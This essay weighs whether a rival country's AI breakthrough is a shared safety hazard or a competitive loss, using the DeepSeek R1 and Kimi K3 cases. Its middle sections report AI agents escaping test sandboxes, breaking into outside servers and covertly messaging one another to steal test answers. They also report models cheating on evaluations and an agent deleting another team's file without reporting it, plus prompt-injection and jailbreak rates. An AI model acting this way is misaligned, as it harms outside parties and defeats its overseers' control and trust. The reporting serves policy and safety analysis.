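# Treating a rival country's AI breakthrough as a shared safety hazard instead of a competitive defeat

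## A rival's AI breakthrough and two ways to describe it

A foreign AI breakthrough is an advance by a rival country's developers that sharply changes other governments' view of what that country's AI can do. The two best-known cases come from China. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to rival leading American systems at a fraction of their cost. In July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close enough to the best American models that some commentators declared that the American lead was over.

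In the competitive-defeat framing, a government describes a rival's AI breakthrough as a loss of position in a race and responds by catching up or holding the rival back. The usual remedy is acceleration, which means building more capable AI faster through money, computing power or lighter rules. In the shared-hazard framing, the government describes the breakthrough as a source of accidents and misuse that threaten every country, including the rival, and responds with measures that both sides take together.

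The definition of a breakthrough depends on what people believe because governments and markets react before they know much. Two weeks after Kimi K3 came out, American analysts' estimates of their country's lead still ranged from a few weeks to eight months.

### Models, safeguards and the ways they fail

An AI model of this kind is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical settings, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training it on data. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. The largest American companies mostly keep their weights private and charge for access to their models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

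Developers also build in safeguards, meaning training and filters intended to make a model refuse harmful requests or to block harmful use. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, said that anyone with an open-weight model's weights can remove these safeguards fairly easily. He added that Kimi K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and needs specialised chips, nearly all made by American firms, so not everyone who downloads the weights can run it.

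Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Prize, described the problem on a World Economic Forum podcast as systems having goals that people did not put in and that go against their instructions. Misuse is harm that the user intends, and it differs by who the user is. Non-state misuse is by criminals, terrorists or other private actors, while state use is a government's use of a model for military, intelligence or political advantage. Beijing and Washington may both want to keep a terrorist from building a biological weapon, but neither has much reason to want its own armed forces to go without AI.

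### What a frame does

In *Framing*, the political communication scholar Entman (1993) defined the term as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable to promote a particular reading of it. A full frame defines a problem, identifies a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. His example was American news coverage of the Cold War. Reporters treated certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels as atheistic aggressors and commended American support for the other side.

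Entman also stressed what a frame leaves out, drawing on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers said the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same expected result. When they said 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 percent chose it.

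The experiment is only a partial analogy for AI. Its two descriptions are logically equivalent, so no further fact could favor one over the other. But the two framings of a foreign breakthrough make different claims about where the danger lies, how large it is and what would reduce it, so evidence can count for or against them. The framings compare as follows on Entman's four points.

| | Competitive-defeat framing | Shared-hazard framing |
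|---|---|---|
| Problem | The rival has gained military, economic or political power at the home country's expense | A more capable system exists that its makers may not fully control and that private actors may turn to harm |
| Cause | The rival's talent and spending, theft of technology, or rules that slowed the home country's developers | Weak methods of control, careless release, and the pressure of the race itself |
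| Judgement | The rival is an adversary, and falling behind it is a failure | Recklessness is wrong in any country, and governments owe each other some care |
| Remedy | Acceleration, export controls, bans, sanctions | Joint evaluation, incident channels, proliferation controls |

In a joint evaluation, bodies from two or more countries test a model's capabilities and safeguards together, or each tests them separately using agreed methods. An incident channel, or hotline, is a standing line that one government uses to warn another of a serious AI event. Proliferation controls are measures to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states and private actors.

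### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and the reaction peaked a week later, on Monday 27 January. Shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers use, fell 17 percent that day and the company lost $593 billion in value, according to MoneyWeek's *China's DeepSeek AI is a 'Sputnik moment' for the US*. Fortune (2025) put the fall in the technology-heavy Nasdaq index at more than 3 percent. DeepSeek said it had spent only $5.6 million on developing its model, which made investors doubt their assumption that better AI would need ever more chips. They were worried about profits and gave little thought to whether R1 was dangerous.

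In a post on 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment" (Fortune, 2025), a phrase that stuck. It referred to the Soviet satellite that shocked Washington in 1957, and implied that the United States should respond as it did then, by spending heavily to overtake its rival. President Donald Trump responded similarly. *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told Republican members of Congress the release should be a "wake-up call" for American industry and a reminder to concentrate on competing to win. In the same speech, according to The Independent, he promised to "unleash our tech companies" and dominate the future.

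Yet Trump also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive", because American firms might copy it and save billions. He was treating the rival's advance as a gain that others can share, which fits neither framing.

The companies reacted by moving faster. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it would bring forward some releases, and Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had trained its model. In government, the breakthrough gave officials a new argument for a policy they had already chosen. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that R1 proved Trump right to revoke his predecessor's executive order on AI. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that Trump had revoked it the day R1 appeared, a week before the market panic. The $500 billion Stargate plan for American data centres also came before the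 panic.

People who saw the breakthrough as a hazard also had a remedy ready. On 29 January, Bengio and a group of independent experts published the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Work on it had begun in 2023. Thirty countries backed it, including the United States and China, which WSLS (2025) called rare cooperation between two countries then battling for supremacy. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) recounts that when Bengio presented the report in Paris the following week, he said DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety" and called for heavier international regulation. In an interview, VinFuture Prize's *‘AI godfather’ sounds the alarm on growing risks in the AI race*, he also worried that terrorists might use freely distributed models such as DeepSeek's for cyberattacks or even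 to develop biological weapons. These warnings were about possible harms, and in January 2025 they carried far less force than a one-day loss of $593 billion.

### Kimi K3, July 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. The day after the release, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) opened by declaring that America's commanding lead was gone. Gordon's *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (2026) compared the market reaction to the earlier DeepSeek shock. The shock was milder this time, with the Nasdaq falling 1.4 percent. According to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the release worsened a sell-off in technology shares that already had other causes.

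Most of the argument was about how far behind China was. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reported that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only the newest models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the old estimate of a six-to-eight-month Chinese lag had collapsed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". McGuire disagreed and still put China six to eight months behind, partly because of a joint American and British government test of K3's hacking ability.

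McGuire's account also shows all four of Entman's parts in the competitive framing. The problem is that China remains close behind. The cause, as the White House alleged, is that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken by "distillation", which means querying another company's model hundreds of thousands or millions of times and training on the answers. The judgement is theft, and the remedy is to cut Chinese firms off from American computing power. Sacks drew another lesson from the same event. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his call for "permissionless innovation" and notes that he had championed it for years. People who agree that the country is losing a race can still disagree over whether to hold the rival back or free their own companies.

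Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, set out three questions that many in Washington thought they now faced: how tightly to control access to the best American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home, and how to get the rest of the world to adopt American technology. These questions about who may have which model leave out what the United States and China might do together.

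*What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House eight days after the model's release, argued that the more pressing question was what models can do, and that the week's most important news came from America. During an internal test, OpenAI models had reportedly found an unknown flaw in a piece of software, escaped their sealed environment, reached a machine with an internet connection and broken into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the test. This happened on American chips in an American data centre, so neither a ban on Chinese models nor sanctions over stolen technology would have prevented it.

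This is a strong argument against assuming that danger comes only from abroad. It does not prove that models from every country are equally dangerous, since one American accident does not show how well Chinese developers control their systems. Chatham House also did not propose joint action by Washington and Beijing. It advised Britain to keep Chinese open-weight models available to British firms and to use the credibility of the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

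An article can warn of danger without framing it as a shared hazard. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) cited an April warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. The article added that some foreign models might have fewer guardrails than American ones. It presented the hazard as real but foreign, and a reader could fairly conclude that the remedy is to keep foreign models out.

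### The argument in five premises

The argument from "this breakthrough is dangerous" to "we should deal with it together with the country that made it" depends on five premises.

1. The main dangers do not depend on nationality. Misalignment and non-state misuse would threaten people everywhere, whichever country's developers built the model.
2. Those dangers are large compared with the loss of relative power. A government that falls behind does lose something, including some protection against state use of AI by its rival. The premise holds that the shared dangers are grave enough to shape policy anyway.
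3. Joint measures reduce the dangers better than acceleration does. A country in the lead might have better defences and more say over the rules, so this needs showing.
4. Each side can take the joint measures without unacceptable exposure. Testing might reveal secrets, and a limit that only one side observes would leave that side weaker.
5. Leaders can win support for the measures at home, including from voters, legislators and companies that have heard for years about a race.

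People can accept the earlier premises and reject the later ones. Somebody who doubts the second can grant that AI is dangerous everywhere and still put the race first. Somebody who accepts the first three but not the fourth has good reason to make the home country's models safer, but no reason to let the rival inspect them. A country can also accept the first premise and act alone. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that the United States test all models, whatever their origin, for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and make access to its market depend on the results. This proposal treats the danger as independent of nationality but doesn't require Beijing's agreement.

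A new model can shift the balance of power and also be unsafe, so the two framings are compatible. Most governments speak as if both were true. On 17 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release, President Xi Jinping told an audience in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and called for it to remain under human control. He was also launching the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House judged to be a competitive move to counter American influence over global rules. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that Beijing's bid to shape those rules would have little success without models as good as K3. In the week of Trump's summit in China, Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that AI "transcends" the usual trade issues. The two governments were by then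 considering official talks on AI.

A single policy can treat a rival's breakthrough as both a shared hazard and a competitive defeat. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, recommends that governments test Chinese models, publish the results and write safety standards that would also apply to American models. It also calls for the United States to "degrade China's AI developers". Washington could do both, but Chinese officials who read the two proposals together would have some reason to see the testing as another attempt to weaken China's developers. The two approaches can also conflict more simply, since a company that brings a release forward has less time to test it.

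The remedy governments choose after a shock may depend on what officials have prepared beforehand. Sacks had his remedy ready both times. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends that supporters of international coordination also prepare in advance, by drafting treaty frameworks and agreeing "red lines" that governments could adopt quickly in an AI crisis. These measures are meant for a crisis in which the danger is plain to everyone. A breakthrough like R1 or Kimi K3 may cause no visible harm and only bring a rival suddenly closer, which makes it harder to argue for joint action.

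## Does the danger depend on which country built the model?

Suppose developers in country B build a model that alarms country A. Country A then faces accidents from misalignment, non-state misuse, and state use by B's government. A rough sum puts these three parts of the danger together:

Danger to A = (chance of an accident × harm reaching A) + (chance of non-state misuse × harm reaching A) + harm to A from state use by B

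Accidents and private misuse have a probability attached because they may never happen, and B's government would prefer that they didn't. State use has a single figure because B's government will almost certainly use a capable model in some way, but A doesn't know how much that will harm it.

B can make the same calculation. It also counts an accident or a terrorist attack as a loss, so both governments have an interest in preventing them, even if the harm would fall unevenly. But B counts its own government's use of the model as a gain. The case for joint measures therefore depends on how large the risks from accidents and misuse are.

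In the following example, which uses invented numbers, two officials in country A assess the same model from country B. They measure harm in arbitrary points and probability per year.

| | First official | Second official |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: chance × harm | 2% × 1,000 = 20 | 0.5% × 1,000 = 5 |
| Non-state misuse: chance × harm | 5% × 600 = 30 | 1% × 600 = 6 |
| State use by B | 10 | 44 |
| Total danger | 60 | 55 |
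| Share from accidents and misuse | 83% | 20% |

The first official sees the breakthrough mostly as a hazard, and the second sees it mostly as a shift in power. They agree on how bad an accident or an attack would be, but disagree about how likely those are and what B's government could do with the model. Knowing how a model ranks against its rivals doesn't resolve either disagreement.

The sum is a simplification because its parts affect one another. For instance, if B's army rushes a model into service, this state use makes an accident more likely. A's own models also carry risks of accident and misuse, which officials can forget when the news is about B. Read strictly, premise 1 means that these risks would be the same size whichever country had built the model. It could also mean only that they are large enough to worry about in every country's models.

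### Models that left their test environments

In the best-documented accident, OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could attack software, with their safeguards reduced. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The test had 898 problems, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents, which are copies of a model that work through many steps on their own, kept trying to solve these. They found a way to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately, and they searched for the answers on other companies' computers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports roughly 1,200 agents and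 more than 70,000 messages.

No person had told the agents to attack an outside company. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, then did it anyway. Others declined to take part. This closely fits the definition of misalignment, because the developers had asked the agents to solve a problem, and some used methods the developers had not allowed.

OpenAI was slow to respond at first. One of its teams had seen early signs of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how significant it was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked it to the intrusion the next day. It then locked away the research model's weights, paused part of the training of its newest models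 and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning in much of its training and testing. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It called the incident a "warning shot" and predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have similar abilities.

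Hugging Face is an American company, so the incident did not clearly show one country's model harming another country. But the agents picked targets where they thought the answers might be, and they would have targeted a server in Paris or Shanghai just as readily. By 31 July, Thailand's cyber agency was alerting the Thai public. ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) noted that the models had affected more outside services than OpenAI first reported.

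A British case is a clearer example of a hazard crossing a border. *Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations" during a routine hacking test in late July. The institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the technical paper's count of 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two challenges. None succeeded, and there was no known harm. The institute's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined Claude Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real and unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

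Other American developers had similar accidents. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from supposedly secure environments. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) says that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

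Then a Chinese model, Kimi K3, escaped its test environment. Frontier Security, an American start-up, was testing the model's skill at cyber defence in an environment from the UK AI Security Institute. The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that instead of solving the task, the model reached the open internet, downloaded the answers and read off the solution. It did not hack anyone. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* adds that K3 exploited a mistake in the environment's setup. It compares this to escapes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which it traces to an error by Irregular, a firm that all three used for testing. Irregular's error doesn't explain the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI says the models got around controls that it had tested.

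American politicians treated K3's escape as a problem with Chinese AI. In a 13 August letter for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Representative Ro Khanna quoted a researcher who said that K3 follows a goal "by any means necessary" and lacks the guardrails to stop it from cheating. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary how the department would keep future Chinese releases from causing similar incidents. Yet K3 had done much less than the American models did that summer, and one likely reason is that it was less capable. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it well below the newest leading models at hacking.

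We cannot tell from these cases, even together, which country's developers have more accidents. The American companies were running the most capable models, testing them hard, and publishing at least some of what went wrong. An American start-up disclosed K3's escape. If a model had escaped inside a Chinese laboratory that month, outsiders might never have heard of it.

### Cheating as a common habit

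Most of these incidents began with a model looking for a shortcut to the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in the same week as the first news of the Hugging Face incident, measured how often that happens. The institute gave models hacking puzzles with fixed rules, didn't prompt them to cheat, and counted any action that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. A second AI system checked the records and may have missed some cases, so the results are minimum figures. Every model sometimes tried to cheat. When the institute asked them afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

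The cheating rates didn't rise or fall consistently with capability. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including the training meant to align it. If that is right, a developer in any country can produce a model that cheats a lot or a little.

Chatham House concluded from the same research that where models were built, or by whom, "tells us little about how they must be governed". The sample can't support the claim about countries, because all five models came from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the models and their rates of attempted cheating, which ran from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

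*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a wider sample of 22 leading models on 23 hacking tasks. Without a warning against cheating, all but one of the models cheated, and they passed 37.1 percent of their successful tasks that way. The sternest warning cut the overall rate of cheating from 33 percent to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four models cheated more when given a warning.

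### How much developers differ

So the tendency is widespread, at least among the models tested, though its strength varies a great deal. Safeguards also vary a great deal in strength, which matters most for misuse by non-state actors.

The best-known comparison of models from different countries comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that tests advanced models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025, reports tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. Two of its findings concern security.

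In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email, to divert it from what its user wants. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. CAISI also tested jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. With a common jailbreaking technique, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

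Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department did the testing, framed the results competitively. He introduced them as a "groundbreaking evaluation of American vs. adversary AI" and said they proved that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. But framing can't explain a gap as wide as 94 to 8 percent. The gap counts against the strict reading of premise 1, because a criminal who wanted help in late 2025 would have had a much easier time getting it from DeepSeek's model.

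The evidence was less clear by the following summer. The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, in June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called its safeguards and security "mixed". None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on it. When CAISI's software refined attacks over many rounds, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. It refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks in developing attacks on software, worded without obvious malice. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

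Part of the remaining gap comes from how people run the models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without added filters, as anyone who downloads it could. The comparison is fair for judging misuse, since a terrorist would choose the unfiltered version, but it is a weaker measure of how carefully Z.ai trains its models. CAISI called its results a lower limit because it left the model's own refusals in place.

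In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers a larger group of companies. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and never reported it. The table combines figures from both sources.

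| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Several, American and Chinese | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

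The two worst results belong to American companies that keep their weights private. Google has one model at 8 percent and another at nearly 63, a wider gap than any plausible average difference between countries. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) attributes the open-weight models near the bottom to the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. But the seven best models all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and no Chinese model came close.

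Small differences in the table mean little because the margins of error are large. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate, for example, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. A model can also do well on one test and badly on another. Faisal reports that on a test of hidden instructions like those in hijacking attacks, Google's newest models were among the strongest, while attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against one of Nvidia's models. A model's nationality alone would be a poor guide to its behaviour for a buyer or a government.

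OpenAI's place at the top, four months after the Hugging Face incident, also suggests that a developer's record can change quickly. These were newer models, and the company had been training specifically against cheating. The result doesn't prove that they are safe, because an average over ordinary tasks may not predict what a model does under unusual pressure. The July agents were running with reduced safeguards on a test they could not solve. OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems in that test.

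### What does depend on nationality

The danger of state use depends on which government can give the developer orders. Remler (2026) bases an argument on this in *Red Lines*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He grants that any capable AI without adequate safeguards carries some risks, but holds that the most significant are "products of the political system" behind Chinese models. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to assist the intelligence services. A policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces access to commercial advances, and Remler writes that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse.

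Remler also cites procurement records that show parts of the Chinese armed forces adopting models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, in some cases for intelligence work. Beihang University, a military research partner, has filed patents that use DeepSeek's models to improve decision-making in drone swarms. Remler thinks these models are good enough for analysis and planning but not yet for wider use in battle.

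This is enough to reject any version of premise 1 that covers all three parts of the danger, but it's less convincing as a ranking of them. Remler limits his framework to risks that come from Communist Party rule and leaves uncontrolled behaviour by AI systems mostly to "a separate body of research", so he never compares the accident risk with the state-use risk. He may be right that the political risks are the largest, but he can't establish that with a framework that leaves out most of the accident risk.

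A state can also use a model built in another country. Remler cites a case in which a likely Chinese attacker used Anthropic's system to run an almost fully automated hacking campaign. He responds that an American company can detect such a customer and cut it off, whereas nobody can do that to an attacker who runs a Chinese model on private machines. That's a good point about who controls access, but it also means that open weights published by an American company would give Beijing the same freedom.

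Chinese officials can make the same argument about American models. Remler mentions reports that Anthropic's models helped the American military choose targets in Iran in 2026, in a campaign that struck more than 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. For Beijing, too, much of the danger of an American breakthrough comes from how the American government might use it. Every government has reason to fear its rival's use of AI, and no agreement about accidents will remove that fear.

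Censorship and hidden backdoors also depend on nationality. A backdoor is a weakness that a developer plants and that only someone who knows about it can use. The evidence of political slant is solid. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Chinese rules require public AI services to reflect "socialist core values", so the slant is deliberate. Running the model on one's own computers keeps the data local but, as Remler points out, does not remove the slant.

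Evidence for planted backdoors is weaker. CAISI mainly found that DeepSeek's model was easy to hijack, a weakness anyone could exploit. A criminal could use it against a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in Chicago, so it is a misuse risk that China shares. A real backdoor would fall under state use. Outsiders may find it hard to tell the two apart, and a cautious government might reasonably keep Chinese models out of its most sensitive systems for that reason alone. A blanket ban would be harder to justify. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used a Chinese model running on its own machines to help defend itself.

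Public evidence about slant may also be shrinking. Khanna's letter for the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP cites reports that CAISI has stopped publishing results on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on either.

A subtler objection is that accidents, though possible anywhere, are more likely where safety institutions are weak. Remler writes that Chinese developers are opaque and systematically underinvest in safeguards against hacking. Z.ai published no safeguard results of its own for GLM-5.2. Chinese developers also tend to release their models' weights, which makes a dangerous model harder to withdraw. OpenAI could restrict access to its research model after the July incident, but Moonshot could not do the same with K3.

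I find no good reason to reject this objection outright, but American institutions aren't a firm standard to measure China's against.

According to Khanna's letter, two heads of CAISI left in 2026, one of them after four days in the job. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares five American developers with three Chinese ones, describes Anthropic's biological testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some detail but records no tests for chemical risk.

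If Chinese developers are more likely to have an accident that reaches the United States, Americans have more reason to care how those developers test their models. This also weakens the objection as an argument for racing ahead, because overtaking China would not make Chinese models any safer.

### What remains of the first two premises

Premise 1 holds only in its weaker reading, that a sufficiently capable model from any country can cause an accident abroad or help a private attacker there. The strict reading fails because accident and misuse risks differ between developers, and American models have the best results on the tests so far. The likelihood of harm depends on how the developer trained the model, what it can do, how closely people monitor it and whether anyone can download it. Nationality matters to these risks mainly because it currently correlates with some of those factors,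 above all the release of weights. The premise must exclude use by states.

Premise 2, that the shared dangers are large enough to shape policy, has less support. The accidents of 2026 did little known harm. Hugging Face lost some private data, the British institute knew of no damage, and K3 only looked up answers. Someone who judged by these events alone could reasonably side with the second official in the example. The first official's case depends on a forecast that more capable models will have worse accidents, and on how much weight to give a disaster that has not happened yet.

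With the invented numbers, the second official's total for accidents and misuse is 11 points, against 44 for state use. The two totals would be equal if the yearly chance of an accident rose from 0.5 to 3.8 percent, or if the chance stayed the same and an accident did 7.6 times as much harm. A small chance of a very large disaster can therefore outweigh everything else in the sum, and experts know least about how likely such a disaster is.

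But acting on the shared dangers can be justified even if they are the smaller part of the total. A joint measure that halved both the accident and the misuse terms would reduce the harm by 25 points on the first official's estimates and by 5.5 on the second's. Even the second official should accept it if it adds less than 5.5 points to the harm that B's government could do.

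## The security dilemma, and when shared danger changes it

A government that considers such a measure has to guess what its rival will do. Suppose country A slows its developers so they can test more, and country B uses the time to pull ahead. A then has a slightly lower chance of an accident but is more exposed to B's army and intelligence services. B has the same worry about A, so both may reject an arrangement that each would have liked, even though neither wants to attack the other.

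John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950), when two powers newly armed with atom bombs dominated the world. He considered groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack or domination, so it gathers power to protect itself. That makes the others less secure, and they "prepare for the worst" in turn. The process has no natural end because no group ever feels entirely safe.

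Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to become safer make other states less safe. By contrast, a person who puts bars on their windows doesn't threaten the neighbors. His best example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British saw it as a threat, often overlooking that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British fleet.

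In Jervis's view, the biggest driver of the dilemma is how much a state would lose by showing restraint while its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. He cites the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Today's disagreement about whether an eight-month lead in AI is comfortable is much the same argument.

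### Jervis's four worlds and where AI belongs

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack has the advantage over defence and whether a state can tell its rival's offensive measures from defensive ones. Together, these two variables give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive measures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states may find policies that leave both safe enough |
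| **Offensive and defensive measures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Nuclear missiles illustrate the second variable. A land-based missile can destroy an enemy's cities in retaliation, but it can also destroy the enemy's missiles in a first strike, so the other side cannot ignore a build-up. Missiles on submarines are of little use against other submarines. If both countries relied on them, each could build as many as it liked without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

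Beliefs about technology can matter more than the technology itself. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to the doubly dangerous world because its leaders believed that attack had a large advantage. He also thought they were wrong, and that if they had understood their weapons, they would have been in the doubly stable world, with no reason to mobilise first.

AI does badly on the second variable because its peaceful and hostile uses are hard to tell apart. The same data centre can train a medical assistant or a tool for breaking into networks, and one model may be good at both. Even safety research can look like an attempt to get ahead. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it both safer and more capable. They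 add that testing whether a model could help someone build biological or nuclear weapons involves information that governments keep secret.

It is harder to say whether AI favours attack. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that moving first may bring large advantages, because developers can scale software up quickly and a breakthrough could therefore soon shift the balance of power. They also describe a system that finds a rival's nuclear weapons so reliably that its owner could destroy them before the rival could respond. In a crisis, the rival might then launch first. But defenders gain from AI too. A model that finds a flaw in software can help the owner repair it, and Hugging Face had an AI model's help against OpenAI's agents. The balance between attack and defence may well differ across hacking, biology and ordinary warfare, and I know of no measure that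 settles it for AI as a whole.

As in 1914, governments will act on what they believe. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) opens with the expectation that the race between the United States and China will intensify as they approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. If a government believes that whoever gets there first wins everything, it will behave as if it lived in the doubly dangerous world.

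Some measures are much less threatening. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away secrets about the weapons. Such a lock makes an accident less likely but doesn't help a country attack. For AI, Bucknall and colleagues think shared safety protocols and research on verifying agreements are good candidates for cooperation.

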